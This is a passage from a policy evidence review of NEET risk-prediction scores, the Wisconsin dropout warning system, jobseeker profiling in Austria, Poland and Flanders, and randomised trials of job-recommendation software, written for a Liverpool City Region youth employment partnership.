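| 40 | 112 | 51 | 46% | 54 |
| 30 | 236 | 73 | 31% | 32 |
| 20 | 452 | 91 | 20% | 14 |

They are approximate. The bands include about 35,000 more pupils than the main sample, and their NEET rates imply an overall rate of 10.5%, not 12%.

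NatCen's high-risk group starts at a score of 60. A list of people with that score or higher is reliable but very short, and includes only about one in eight of those who went on to have a long NEET spell. Lowering the threshold to 30 raises that share to about 70%, but the list then also includes more than twice as many people who did not have a long spell. Liverpool City Region had about 16,000 pupils per year group in NatCen's data. At national rates, roughly 300 of them would score 60 or more and 3,800 would score 30 or more. The real numbers would be higher because the region's pupils have more risk factors. The partners need to know how many young people their advisers can see before they choose a threshold.

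NatCen calculated all these figures on the same pupils it used to estimate the weights. Researchers normally test a model on different people from those used to build it, because a model can fit chance patterns in its original data. With over a million pupils and about 40 weights, using the same pupils probably inflates the results very little. The bigger worry is that NatCen has not tested the index on anyone who left school after 2012.

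In NatCen's data, 7% of pupils missed at least a tenth of Year 11. By 2024/25 the figure was 27%, according to the Department for Education's *Risk factors for becoming NEET* (2026). Absence on that scale was probably a sign of serious trouble when it was rare, but now that it is common, a weight based on the older data may well exaggerate the risk for a typical absent pupil. The ranking might still hold, but the percentages attached to each score probably wouldn't. The weights in any tool for Liverpool should be re-estimated using data on more recent pupils.

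### The earlier Warwick project

A more complicated model might predict better than a weighted sum. In 2022 Data Science for Social Good UK, a University of Warwick programme, built a model for Buckinghamshire Council to predict which pupils would be NEET at 17 or 18. The model used gradient boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees and can account for interactions between risk factors.

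The project's best-known claim is that its model produced 51% fewer false positives than a RONI. Mulgund, Humphries and colleagues explain in *Predicting Students at Risk of Becoming NEET* that this figure applies when both tools miss the same share of pupils who became NEET. When the team instead let both tools flag the same number of pupils, the new model found 20 more of the 167 who became NEET than the RONI did. A council could therefore have about half as many false positives or find somewhat more of the pupils who become NEET, but not both in full.

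In the published results, the model flagged 111 of the 167 pupils who became NEET and did not flag 5,844 of the other 6,231. Its sensitivity and specificity were both better than those of the hypothetical tool above, but only 22% of its flags were correct because fewer than 3% of the pupils became NEET. The project's headline accuracy of 92.8% is lower than the 97% it would have achieved by predicting that no pupil would become NEET.

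The programme also estimated that its model could find 4,193 more NEET students a year across the UK than a RONI, an increase of 22%. In Buckinghamshire, the model found 111 pupils and a RONI found 91, which is also a 22% increase, so the national estimate appears to be extrapolated from those 20 extra pupils. Buckinghamshire has one of the lowest NEET rates in England, so its results are a poor guide to Knowsley.

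The Warwick and NatCen models predict different outcomes at different ages, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which is better. But Warwick's comparison with a RONI is evidence that councils can improve on counting points, and the size of the improvement depends on how they set the threshold.

### Bias in the records

Risk scores draw on past decisions, such as head teachers' decisions to exclude pupils and social workers' decisions that children need to go into care. Some of those decisions were unfair. If a school excluded some pupils more readily than others for the same behaviour, a model would give those pupils higher scores.

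NatCen's approach limits the effect of prejudice because the outcome comes from records of study, work and benefits, not from anyone's opinion of the young person. A factor that reflected only prejudice should therefore get a small weight, and exclusion does get a small weight. The Warwick model is more exposed because its most important predictor was the level of support that caseworkers thought a pupil needed. Its predictions therefore partly reproduced the caseworkers' judgement, and would have reproduced their blind spots as well.

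Poverty is a more awkward predictor because, on NatCen's weights, two pupils with the same attendance and exam results can get quite different scores if one of them has had free school meals for years. Offering that pupil more help is reasonable, but imposing more obligations is much less so. *Risk factors for becoming NEET* followed 4,417 people who were in Year 9 in 2013, combining school records with surveys about their lives. Pupils on free school meals had a higher NEET rate, but other risk factors that were more common among them explained the difference. Free school meals may therefore be a proxy for things that schools don't record, in which case better data might reduce the problem.

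NatCen left sex and ethnicity out of the index because it wanted factors that services could do something about. When it tested adding them to the Year 11 model, the AUROC did not rise. That is a decent reason to leave them out, but it doesn't show that the scores are equally accurate for every group. NEET rates in the sample ranged from 3% among Chinese pupils to 38% among pupils from Gypsy, Roma and Irish Traveller families. The latter group had only 1,495 pupils, so the index could be badly wrong about them without visibly affecting a statistic calculated over a million people. NatCen did not publish error rates by group. The Liverpool partners should publish them for any score they use, which means keeping data on sex and ethnicity for checking even if the score doesn't include them.

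A score that ignores sex could underestimate the risk for young men now, so there is some reason to check its accuracy for them. Men and women had almost the same rate of long NEET spells in NatCen's sample. But in the Department's younger sample, men were six percentage points more likely than women to have a NEET spell of six months or more at 17 to 19, and the recorded risk factors explained little or none of the gap.

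### People missing from the data

Pupils with the worst problems often have the least complete records. Warburton and colleagues (2024) linked records for 8,118 young people in Bradford and found GCSE data missing for 10% of them. Pupils who did badly in the exams they took were more likely to have results missing for other exams. The Warwick team could not score pupils with too many gaps in their records, and put them on a separate list. NatCen excluded 35,154 people, many of them probably educated at home. Staff in Blackpool said home-educated children were especially likely to become NEET if their parents had withdrawn them from school after exclusions or long absences.

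A missing record can be useful if the software treats it as information. NatCen put pupils with no valid primary school reading result in a separate category, and 31% of them became NEET, about the same as pupils who fell below the expected standard. The Warwick team's separate list could be valuable for the same reason, if someone reads it. It would be dangerous to count a missing record as no risk, because a teenager who has dropped out of every database would then get a low risk score. Published figures for the end of 2022 suggest this could easily happen, since some councils recorded 10% of their young people as having a vulnerable characteristic and others recorded none.

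Councils also lack outcome data for some young people. In Buckinghamshire, more than 5% of 17 and 18-year-olds had an unknown destination, compared with just over 2% who were known to be NEET. The unknown group resembled the NEET group in exam results and local deprivation. A model trained on council tracking data is based mainly on the people the council managed to find. Public Sector Executive reported that ministers were writing to 26 councils that could not account for 3% or more of their teenagers. Linking to tax and benefit records, as NatCen did, largely avoids this problem, but an ordinary council cannot do it alone.

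### Using a national model locally

The small council effects in NatCen's model don't quite show that one national model would suit everywhere. The model lets the general level of risk vary between councils, but it assumes that each risk factor has the same weight in Wirral as in Surrey.

The Warwick work gives some reason to doubt this. Free school meals were a poor predictor in Buckinghamshire, although they are among the strongest in NatCen's national data. Data Science for Social Good UK's *Predicting students at risk of becoming NEET* extended the work in 2023 to Bradford, Wolverhampton and Solihull, where free school meals were among the main indicators. Differences in method could explain part of the contrast, but so could differences between a rich county and poorer cities.

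Schools may also matter. *The relationship between school characteristics and students becoming ‘not in education, employment or training’* (Evans, Warburton and Birks, 2026) linked NEET rates to schools' achievement and suspension rates, among other factors. NatCen removed individual schools from its model, partly because it could not identify them and partly because a school's effect on its pupils can change within a few years.

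The old data for Liverpool City Region include more than 5,000 long NEET spells, enough for researchers to check whether the national weights rank local pupils correctly and to re-estimate them if not. Doing this for Halton alone, which had 451 cases, would be much less reliable.

### People aged 19 to 24

School records don't cover what happens after a pupil leaves, such as starting a job, having a baby, going through a mental health crisis or taking a degree. Most NEET people are over 18, so a score calculated at 16 might be of little use for most of them.

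The Department's study suggests that school records still help predict who will become NEET at that age, though some of the information in them becomes less predictive. The figures here are percentage-point increases in NEET risk after allowing for the other factors.

| Risk factor | NEET at 17 to 19 | NEET at 20 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Education, health and care plan (for substantial special needs) | 16 | 20 |
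| Missed at least 10% of Years 10 and 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Fewer than five good GCSEs including English and maths | 7 | 5 |
| No leisure activities | 4 | 10 |

Leisure activities, which schools do not record, more than doubled in importance as a predictor. Low engagement with school, contact with social services and absence in the earlier years of secondary school all predicted being NEET at 17 to 19 but had no clear link with it at 20 to 24. Having a child by 19 was a very strong predictor, though it applied to only 41 people in the study.

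A large share of people who are NEET in their early twenties did not previously appear to be at high risk. Among people with fewer than three risk factors, 20% were NEET for six months or more between the ages of 20 and 24, compared with 53% of those with ten or more. But the first group was almost four times the size of the second, so by a rough calculation it accounted for nearly a quarter of all NEET people, while the second accounted for about a sixth. A service that concentrated on people with the highest scores would therefore miss most of those it was meant to help.

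For this age group, recent events are likely to be more useful than old records from school. A college's attendance records, for example, can show that a student stopped turning up a few weeks ago. I.AI's engineers would have to test such signals themselves, because neither NatCen nor the Warwick team included anything that happened after Year 11.

### What past data cannot show

A test on past data can measure how well a score predicts who became NEET when nobody was using the score, but not whether using it helps. The people most likely to become NEET are not necessarily those an adviser can help most. For example, a pupil with a score of 75 may need years of specialist care, while one with a score of 35 may need only a single conversation about apprenticeships.

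The weights also don't show what would happen if someone removed a risk factor. Youth Futures Foundation's *NEET Prevention through Early Risk Identification* illustrates the index with an imaginary boy whose score falls from 68 to 45 by Year 10 after caseworkers improve his attendance. His score falls because the index adds fewer points when he misses less school, but his real chances improve only if absence was causing the problem and wasn't just a symptom of something at home. His score then rises to 48 after he passes his GCSEs, probably because each school year has its own model and scale, so an adviser would be wrong to read the rise as a setback.

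A score also becomes harder to check once advisers start using it. If they help a flagged pupil and she finds a job, she will appear in the records as a false positive. A council that re-estimated its weights on those records could conclude that her risk factors were harmless and stop flagging pupils like her.

The studies also lack the comparison that matters most for Liverpool, which is between software and the people who know the pupils. Warwick compared its model with a RONI, and NatCen compared its models with one another. Milburn believes schools can already tell who is at risk. To test this, heads of year could list the pupils they are worried about before seeing any scores, and researchers could check their list and the software's two years later. The partnership will have ended by then, but the lists would have to be drawn up in 2027, before the scores start to influence teachers'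 judgement.

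## Studies of risk scores used by schools, councils and job centres

Some English councils have used RONIs to flag pupils for over a decade, but no published study has measured whether the flags keep young people in education or work. IFF Research, a social research agency, discovered this in early 2025, when it planned an evidence review for Youth Futures Foundation and found too little to review, so it studied how seven councils use their RONIs instead. Johnson, Agur and colleagues carried out 27 interviews with council staff, schools, a college and careers organisations, and held a discussion with eight young people.

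Most of the interviewees run or use the tools, so the study is better evidence of how councils use them than of whether they are effective. The seven councils may also be keener on the tools than most. The researchers dropped an eighth council because they could not get its schools and other local bodies to take part.

### How seven English councils use their RONIs

In four of the seven areas, the council draws up a list of pupils at risk and schools correct it. In two, the council and schools decide together. In area A, a northern urban council with a high NEET rate, schools draw up the list themselves.

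Area A used to have its own RONI, based on broad factors such as free school meals and time in care, but it produced too many false positives. The council now asks each school to name 20 to 30 Year 11 pupils, because its NEET team cannot take on more than 30 per school. Each school uses its own mix of factors, but the schools would prefer a more consistent method.

Schools in area A rate pupils red, amber or green, and the council's team mostly works with the amber ones. Red pupils usually already have help from other services, for example with their mental health, and are not ready for careers advice. A list ranked by risk would have put the wrong pupils at the top for this team. Another council told the researchers that the pupils who engaged best with its support had attendance within a particular range, so it added that range to its RONI as a sign of who would benefit. Predicting who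 would benefit is more useful than predicting risk alone, although pupils who engage well may also be the ones who would have managed without help.

Area E has the system closest to the ambitious version of the Liverpool plan. It combines records from schools, social care, youth justice, the NHS and the Department for Work and Pensions, and uses a machine learning model to weight them based on what happened to earlier pupils. Staff see a list of each pupil's vulnerabilities and suggested support. The council tells schools that the output is only a guide and doesn't replace their knowledge of the child.

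Area D's method is simpler and possibly more informative. The council and the school score every pupil separately, then meet to discuss the ones they disagree about. If area D has kept both sets of scores, it could already compare them with what the pupils went on to do and find out whether the council's data or the school's knowledge predicted this better.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that data adds to what teachers know. Schools that piloted area G's revised RONI said it had picked out pupils who were "flying under the radar" while staff concentrated on others. But staff in area C found that their RONI often missed the "invisible middle", their term for pupils who had few recorded risk factors but still needed support.

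### What happens after the flag

Money was the most common obstacle. Area B took special educational needs out of its RONI because so many pupils had them, and kept only the formal plans that cover more substantial needs. Staff knew this would miss some pupils. Even then, the council could not help everyone at high risk and had to choose those at very high risk. In area E, a service that helped young people with college applications and interviews closed for lack of funding shortly after the council built the most advanced tool in the study.

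Schools also made less use of the technology than its designers intended. Some could see risk scores that changed daily, but they typically waited for the council's annual list before acting. i.AI could easily spend months building a live dashboard that advisers open only once a year. A careers lead in area C kept the list from teachers so that they would not form preconceptions about the pupils on it. This protects pupils from being labelled, but it also means that teachers, who see them every day, cannot act on the list.

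Schools also thought that area A's council offered its support too late, from February of Year 11. Several councils now score pupils from Year 7, but the schools the researchers spoke to in area C still waited until Year 10 or 11 to use the scores.

One of the more promising uses of the RONI was when pupils moved to college. Colleges in area E had complained that they might have prevented some students from dropping out if they had known about the students' difficulties. Schools and colleges there now meet during the year to plan for pupils at risk. Schools use these meetings to share what they already know, so the meetings would be worth holding even if the RONI predicted badly.

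The young people in the discussion group were less impressed than the professionals. They thought schools were bad at noticing who needed help, and said some pupils hide their problems because they do not trust teachers or do not want to look as if they are struggling. They also felt college visits and work experience tended to go to high achievers.

### Claims of success

Area D reported that 98% to 99% of its Year 11 leavers were in a positive destination by November. The Department for Education's July 2026 guide for schools and colleges describes a school with no or almost no NEET leavers for four years running. Neither gives a comparison. The Youth Futures Foundation study used 4.5% to 6% as an average NEET rate for 16 and 17-year-olds, so a typical council might have about 95% of them in education or work. A school in a good year could do better than that by chance. Area D's schools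 did not think they could prove that the RONI had caused their results.

Essex County Council has published a little more about its tool, which scores pupils on 15 categories, including attendance, exclusions and youth justice, and presents the results on two dashboards, one with names and one without. The council's *Empowering Early Intervention* (2025) describes a test in which staff took young people who were already NEET and checked whether the tool would have flagged them. The council reported a high success rate but gave no figures in the text. This test would measure how many future NEET people the tool misses, but not how many pupils it flags wrongly, so a tool that flagged every pupil would get a perfect score. The council also credits the tool with keeping more students in education, but does not say how many or compared with what.

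The Department's guide tells schools to evaluate their RONIs regularly, and many would like to. Staff in area G wanted to look up the previous scores of everyone who had become NEET, but did not have time. A government-published study plan, *Evaluating strategies for young people at risk of becoming NEET* (2026), covers good practice in schools and colleges, partnerships and how inspectors look at this work. Its published aims do not include measuring the effect of flagging a young person.

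Four of Liverpool City Region's six councils (Liverpool, Sefton, St Helens and Wirral) contributed to the Department for Education's January 2025 guidance on RONIs, and the Department's own tool is now available to all six. i.AI's engineers should find out what advisers do with the lists they already get before building another tool.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The best evidence on the effect of flagging someone as at risk comes from the United States, where over half of public schools had some kind of early warning system by 2015. In 2012 Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated the chance that pupils aged about 10 to 14 would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income, race and school size. High school counsellors used the results to decide which new pupils to look at first.

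*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 of these pupils until their expected graduation date. The scores ranked them well. About 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of those at high risk. The AUROC was 0.80, close to that of the best English models.

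To find out whether the label itself made a difference, the researchers used the fact that the state had set a cut-off. In nearly all cases, pupils with an estimated chance of graduating below about 75.5% got the high-risk label, and those just above it got the moderate one. A pupil at 75.4% and a pupil at 75.6% are practically the same, apart from the label. If more of the first kind graduate, the label is the likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and in this case it fits the equation

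Y = a + τH + bd + cHd

to pupils close to the cut-off. Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 if not, H is 1 if the pupil got the higher-risk label, and d is the distance between the pupil's score and the cut-off. The terms with b and c allow for the ordinary tendency of pupils with better scores to graduate more often. What remains is τ, the jump at the cut-off, which is the effect of the label.

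| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2.2 percentage points higher | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | 4.8 percentage points higher | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

Both ranges include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. But both estimates point towards a benefit, and a small one seems more likely than none. The full 4.8 points is harder to believe, because it would be a large effect for a one-word label on a screen. It is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school near the bottom third and one near the top sixth.

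The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cut-off. It doesn't show how the label affected a pupil with a 30% chance of graduating, who might have needed far more help than a counsellor could give.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help followed, so we can't tell what the counsellors did for the pupils they looked at. If the label had no effect, tutoring may not work, pupils may not have received any, or pupils with the moderate label may have received just as much. The explanation is not that districts never looked at the scores, because the researchers compared only those that logged on at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total.

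Randomised trials of similar systems have been no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly fewer pupils with very poor attendance, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Two years is too short to see whether most pupils graduate, so these trials do not rule out a later benefit.

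The Wisconsin scores also differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 0.35 and others closer to 0.6. A school working up from the lowest score would therefore have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

Some former pupils objected to the labels themselves. One told The Markup that she had succeeded because people around her cared and gave her a second chance, and that calling children high risk denied them that chance (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). Wisconsin used the algorithm until 2023.

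### Whether to score pupils or schools

Perdomo and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in June 2025, also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils. One used all the available data, and the other used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on another 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% with the highest predicted risk under each model.

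Of the pupils chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by school and district. The researchers argue that this gap hardly matters, because if support adds five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, giving it to either group of 4,400 would produce 220 more graduates.

Their argument depends on the support working equally well for both groups. The group chosen by individual scores has about 1,716 pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate, and the group chosen by school has about 1,408. If the support instead got one in eight of these pupils to graduate, it would produce about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. Individual scores would then be worth having, if they cost little. But the pupils chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, and may have been easier to help. Nobody has tested which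 assumption is right.

Choosing schools rather than individual pupils also avoids the need for sensitive records about each child, and it allows for remedies such as smaller classes, which a school can't provide to one pupil at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it would be a much more actionable way to improve graduation rates. However, it misses struggling pupils in good schools.

The result may not carry over to Merseyside. Wisconsin is highly segregated, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. The researchers warn against applying their conclusions to places with a different make-up. In England, knowing a pupil's council area adds little to a prediction of whether they will become NEET, but the NatCen study that showed this left individual schools out of its model. The partners could repeat the Wisconsin comparison with local records before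 asking six councils to share data on every teenager. The results would apply only to pupils, because a 21-year-old who has left education cannot be reached by targeting schools.

### Scoring jobseekers in Austria, Poland and Flanders

For people over 18, public employment services are a closer parallel than schools. They have long had to decide which jobseekers get expensive help. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) distinguishes three ways of deciding: caseworkers' judgement, fixed rules such as age limits, and statistical models.

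Austria's employment service, the AMS, began developing a statistical model in 2016 to estimate a person's chance of finding work from factors including age, sex, education, health and the regional job market. One version predicted whether they would have three months of employment within seven months of registering. The AMS then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, and their group affected which support they could get.

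*Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reported that the agency's model gave lower scores to women, disabled people and people from outside the EU. One possible defence is that the scores accurately described a job market in which these groups do worse. That would be reasonable if people with low scores got more help, but if they get less, the agency adds to their disadvantage.

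Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, before its full roll-out, so nobody found out whether the sorting got more people into work. The AMS won its first appeal, but the supreme administrative court sent the case back for reconsideration on 21 December 2023. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) treat that judgment as an early test case for automated decisions by public bodies. On 1 September 2025 a lower court ruled that the system did not breach data protection law, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

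The court's ruling in favour of the AMS came too late to be of use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the AMS had already had to delete all the data and that the project is over. The dispute lasted five years, and the Liverpool partnership has one year.

Poland put its system into full use in 2014. Job centre staff asked each unemployed person a standard set of questions, and a computer used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help available. People in the third profile, with the worst prospects, could get very little help. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that part of the legal basis was unconstitutional, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

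*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reported that the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, was using scores that estimate the risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers and managers used them only to decide whom to contact first, starting with jobseekers at higher risk. Those at low risk waited longer for a call but did not lose the right to any service. This is probably the safest of the three designs, and the most like a sorted list for advisers in Liverpool.

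It still depends on the untested assumption that a prediction of long-term unemployment also reliably estimates how much a programme would help. The same paper points out that nobody has properly argued for this.

### Whether advisers follow the score

The Liverpool partners have promised that trained professionals will always decide what support a young person gets. The value of that promise depends on whether professionals disagree with the software in practice, and the evidence on this varies greatly between countries.

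In Poland, job centre staff could change the computer's profile of a person but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This is more likely because staff had little time and little reason to argue than because the profiles were usually right, since even a very good model is wrong about more than one person in a hundred.

The economists Behncke, Frölich and Lechner ran a randomised experiment in several Swiss job centres. Half the caseworkers received statistical predictions of which programme would suit each client best, and the other half worked as usual. Those who received the predictions could ignore them and largely did, so the experiment could show very little about whether following them would have helped anyone.

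The software's different roles probably explain much of the contrast. In Poland, the profile was an official step in the process, and accepting it took no effort. In Switzerland, the prediction was extra information for a choice that caseworkers were used to making themselves. The default result when an adviser does nothing may therefore matter more than whether the rules allow the adviser to disagree.

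English schools fall somewhere in between. In one northern city described in the Department for Education's guidance, the council flags about 30% of Year 11 pupils, and about 20% of the year group remain on the list after schools review it. Schools therefore reject about a third of the flags, and they can also add pupils the council missed. They have from October to January to review the list, they know the pupils, and the council expects an answer about each one. An adviser who has ten minutes and a file on someone they don't know is in a much weaker position to disagree with a score.

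Disagreeing is also useful only if the adviser is right. A teacher who takes a pupil off the list because he has a supportive mother may be correcting an error or making one. The guidance does not say how many of the pupils taken off the list later became NEET. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the schools' review made the list more accurate.

Training and written instructions are weak evidence of what advisers will do. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reported that the court accepted that advisers had a real role in decisions and did not just approve the computer's results. An earlier judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's supreme administrative court, records the AMS's guidelines meant to ensure that advisers questioned the scores. But the regulator had feared that some advisers would rely on the score alone, and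 guidelines cannot show whether they would have.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that building a social goal into a prediction can backfire, because decision-makers who do not share the goal may ignore the prediction altogether. For example, if i.AI adjusted a score to favour young people whom services usually overlook, advisers who didn't know why might conclude that the tool was broken.

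Liverpool could measure all this cheaply if the software recorded the score, what the adviser decided and why, what help the young person received and what happened afterwards. If advisers almost never rejected the tool's scores, that would be a warning that they were not really deciding. A very high rejection rate would mean that they had stopped using the tool. To find out whether the adviser or the tool is right when they disagree, the partners would also have to follow up the young people whom advisers took off the list.

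## Trials of job advice from software and from people

Researchers have tested job advice much more thoroughly than risk scores. Several European employment services have allowed randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the advice, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the advice. In most of these trials, the advice changed how people searched for work. Fewer trials found that it increased the number of people who got jobs, and the increases were usually small.

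### How software matches people to jobs

A recommender system needs information about the person, information about the jobs, and a rule for ranking them.

The system that Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built for Sweden's public job board uses only clicks. It starts from a huge table of which jobseekers opened which adverts. The software then gives each person 128 numbers (x) and each vacancy another 128 (y), and calculates

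score = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₁₂₈y₁₂₈

The system adjusts the numbers until adverts people opened score high and those they didn't open score low. It then recommends the highest-scoring adverts that a person hasn't yet seen. In effect, people get the adverts that others with similar clicks have opened. The system cannot make recommendations for anyone who has clicked on fewer than three vacancies in the past month, which would include most school leavers on their first visit.

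Other systems need less from the user. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, asked people to name an occupation, then listed others that need similar skills or that workers in that occupation often move to. This works on a first visit if the person can name an occupation. France's La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm") uses past hiring records to predict which employers are about to recruit, whether or not they have advertised.

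The designer must also decide what to rank by. Ranking by clicks favours attractive jobs that the person may have little chance of getting, and ranking by the chance of being hired favours jobs they may not want. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked out a rule that combines the two:

value of showing a job = p × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance of being hired after applying. Δ is how much better the job is than continuing to look, after allowing for the effort of applying and the risk of rejection. σ is how much people's tastes vary in ways the software can't measure. The chance that the person applies is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The table applies these formulas to three imaginary jobs, with σ set to 1.

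| Job | Chance of being hired (p) | Δ | Chance of applying | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee sound engineer | 5% | 2 | 88% | 0.11 |
| Trainee electrician | 20% | 1 | 73% | 0.26 |
| Night cleaner | 50% | −2 | 12% | 0.06 |

A system that predicts applications would rank the sound engineer first, one that predicts hiring would rank the cleaner first, and the formula ranks the electrician first.

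In two experiments with the French employment service, rankings that drew on both kinds of information got more clicks and applications than the service's existing ones. Ranking by predicted applications was nearly as good as using the full formula, so a small team could reasonably start with that method. The experiments compared rankings with one another and did not measure whether recommendations got more people into work.

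### What a language model does differently

A language-model adviser is a chatbot that writes new answers in each conversation. It can ask a 17-year-old what she liked at school and point out that an employer might value her experience of looking after her grandmother. It therefore doesn't need a click history or a target occupation.

A language model on its own has no list of this week's vacancies in Birkenhead, and it may recommend a course that doesn't exist. Developers reduce this problem by having the software look up real documents before it answers. JobMate, the experimental system in *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026), collects career stories that people have posted online. It turns the complete ones into characters that users can talk to, and looks up the others to support the conversation. A Liverpool tool would need to look up local vacancies and courses, and someone would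 have to keep those listings up to date.

The two kinds of software can also work together, with a recommender system choosing the jobs and a language model explaining them.

### Suggested occupations in Edinburgh and Manchester

Belot and colleagues invited 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, they offered half of them a page that suggested related occupations and had cost £20,000 to design. That half got 44% more interviews than the other half. Most of the gain went to people who had searched in only a few occupations, while those who already searched widely did not benefit.

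There was no sign that the extra interviews led to extra jobs. What Works Growth, a centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, noted that the estimated effect on finding work was negative, though not statistically significant. The trial was too small to establish whether there was an effect. But employers may well interview people from other occupations and then hire someone with experience, so a tool in Liverpool could look successful if judged by interviews without getting anyone into work.

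The same economists then ran a trial in Greater Manchester, which is the closest parallel to the Liverpool partnership. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, studied 1,394 people on a government programme for disabled and long-term unemployed people. More than half had a disability, and those who had worked before had been unemployed for more than five years on average. The software suggested up to ten alternatives to each occupation a person chose, along with 18 common jobs that need no qualifications.

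Only 57% of the participants ever searched on the platform. Among those who did, the suggestions raised the share who found a job lasting at least six months by 3 to 5 percentage points. Without the suggestions, that share was 16% after ten months. Only people who had been unemployed for more than 18 months benefited, gaining about 7 points.

The suggestions probably caused some of this, because participants who saw them and found stable work were more likely to be in one of the 18 suggested jobs. But the main result only just passed a lenient statistical test, and failed it once the researchers included people who never searched. The benefit also came partly from steering people towards work that needs no qualifications. That may be welcome after five years of unemployment, but is more doubtful for a 19-year-old who could have trained for a better job.

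### Larger trials in Sweden, France and the Netherlands

Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested their recommender system on 1.9 million users of the Swedish job board. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a French trial in which researchers emailed about 500,000 of 800,000 jobseekers links to firms on La Bonne Boîte. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* reports a French trial of a website offering personal job-search tips. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) used a model to predict which jobseekers were too pessimistic about their prospects. They compared occupation suggestions with messages encouraging these people to search harder and aim for better pay.

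| Trial | People | Change in search | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Barbanchon and colleagues | 1.9 million | 0.4% more clicks | Employment rate 0.65% higher |
| Behaghel and colleagues | 800,297 | Applications to suggested firms up by about 1 percentage point | No clear overall effect; 1% more people hired on short contracts |
| *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* | 212,277 | Modest changes in search methods | None over 18 months |
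| Crépon and colleagues, encouraging messages | 52,465 in the whole trial | 0.9 hours more a week | 2.9 points higher among those who had been searching little |

The Swedish gain of 0.65% is tiny for any one person. If half of a group would have had jobs anyway, it means about three more people in work per thousand, which is still worthwhile for a system that costs almost nothing per user. Recommending a vacancy made a person 10% more likely to work for that employer, and this effect was twice as large for young people. However, this is stronger evidence that recommendations influence where young people work than that they influence whether young people work.

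In the trial by Behaghel and colleagues, the advice was good but people rarely followed it. An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to an average firm on the platform, although only one in 143 succeeded. A quarter of the people who were emailed clicked on a link, and few sent an application they wouldn't have sent anyway. Persuading people to apply would have achieved more than improving the predictions further.

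Belot and colleagues suggest that the tips website may have failed because its advice wasn't directly linked to vacancies. A chatbot that only gives advice on CVs and interviews would have the same weakness.

Suggesting other occupations seems to work best for people looking for work in occupations with poor long-term prospects. Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025) sent suggestions to Dutch jobseekers, and those in this group had 5% to 6% more employment, hours and income after 18 months. A young person who applies only to shops might benefit in the same way. But Behaghel and colleagues found that applications within a person's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those to more distant ones, so a tool shouldn't suggest a change to everyone.

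The encouraging messages are the most interesting idea for young people who have lost confidence, because they don't require anyone to consider a new occupation and they helped some of the people who had been doing least. They could backfire, though. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial in which information about typical wages led jobseekers to hold out for better pay and take longer to find work. The French team limited this risk by selecting people whose expectations were probably too low.

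The researchers also don't fully understand why advice works. In the same trial, suggesting occupations led people with realistic expectations to apply for more jobs, but there was no measurable increase in the work they found. Pessimistic people largely ignored the suggestions, yet more of them found work, apparently because the message prompted them to contact employers on their own initiative.

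### When too many people get the same advice

Because there are more unemployed people than vacancies, advice can help one person get a job that another applicant would have got. It raises total employment only if it helps fill a vacancy that would otherwise have stayed empty or taken longer to fill.

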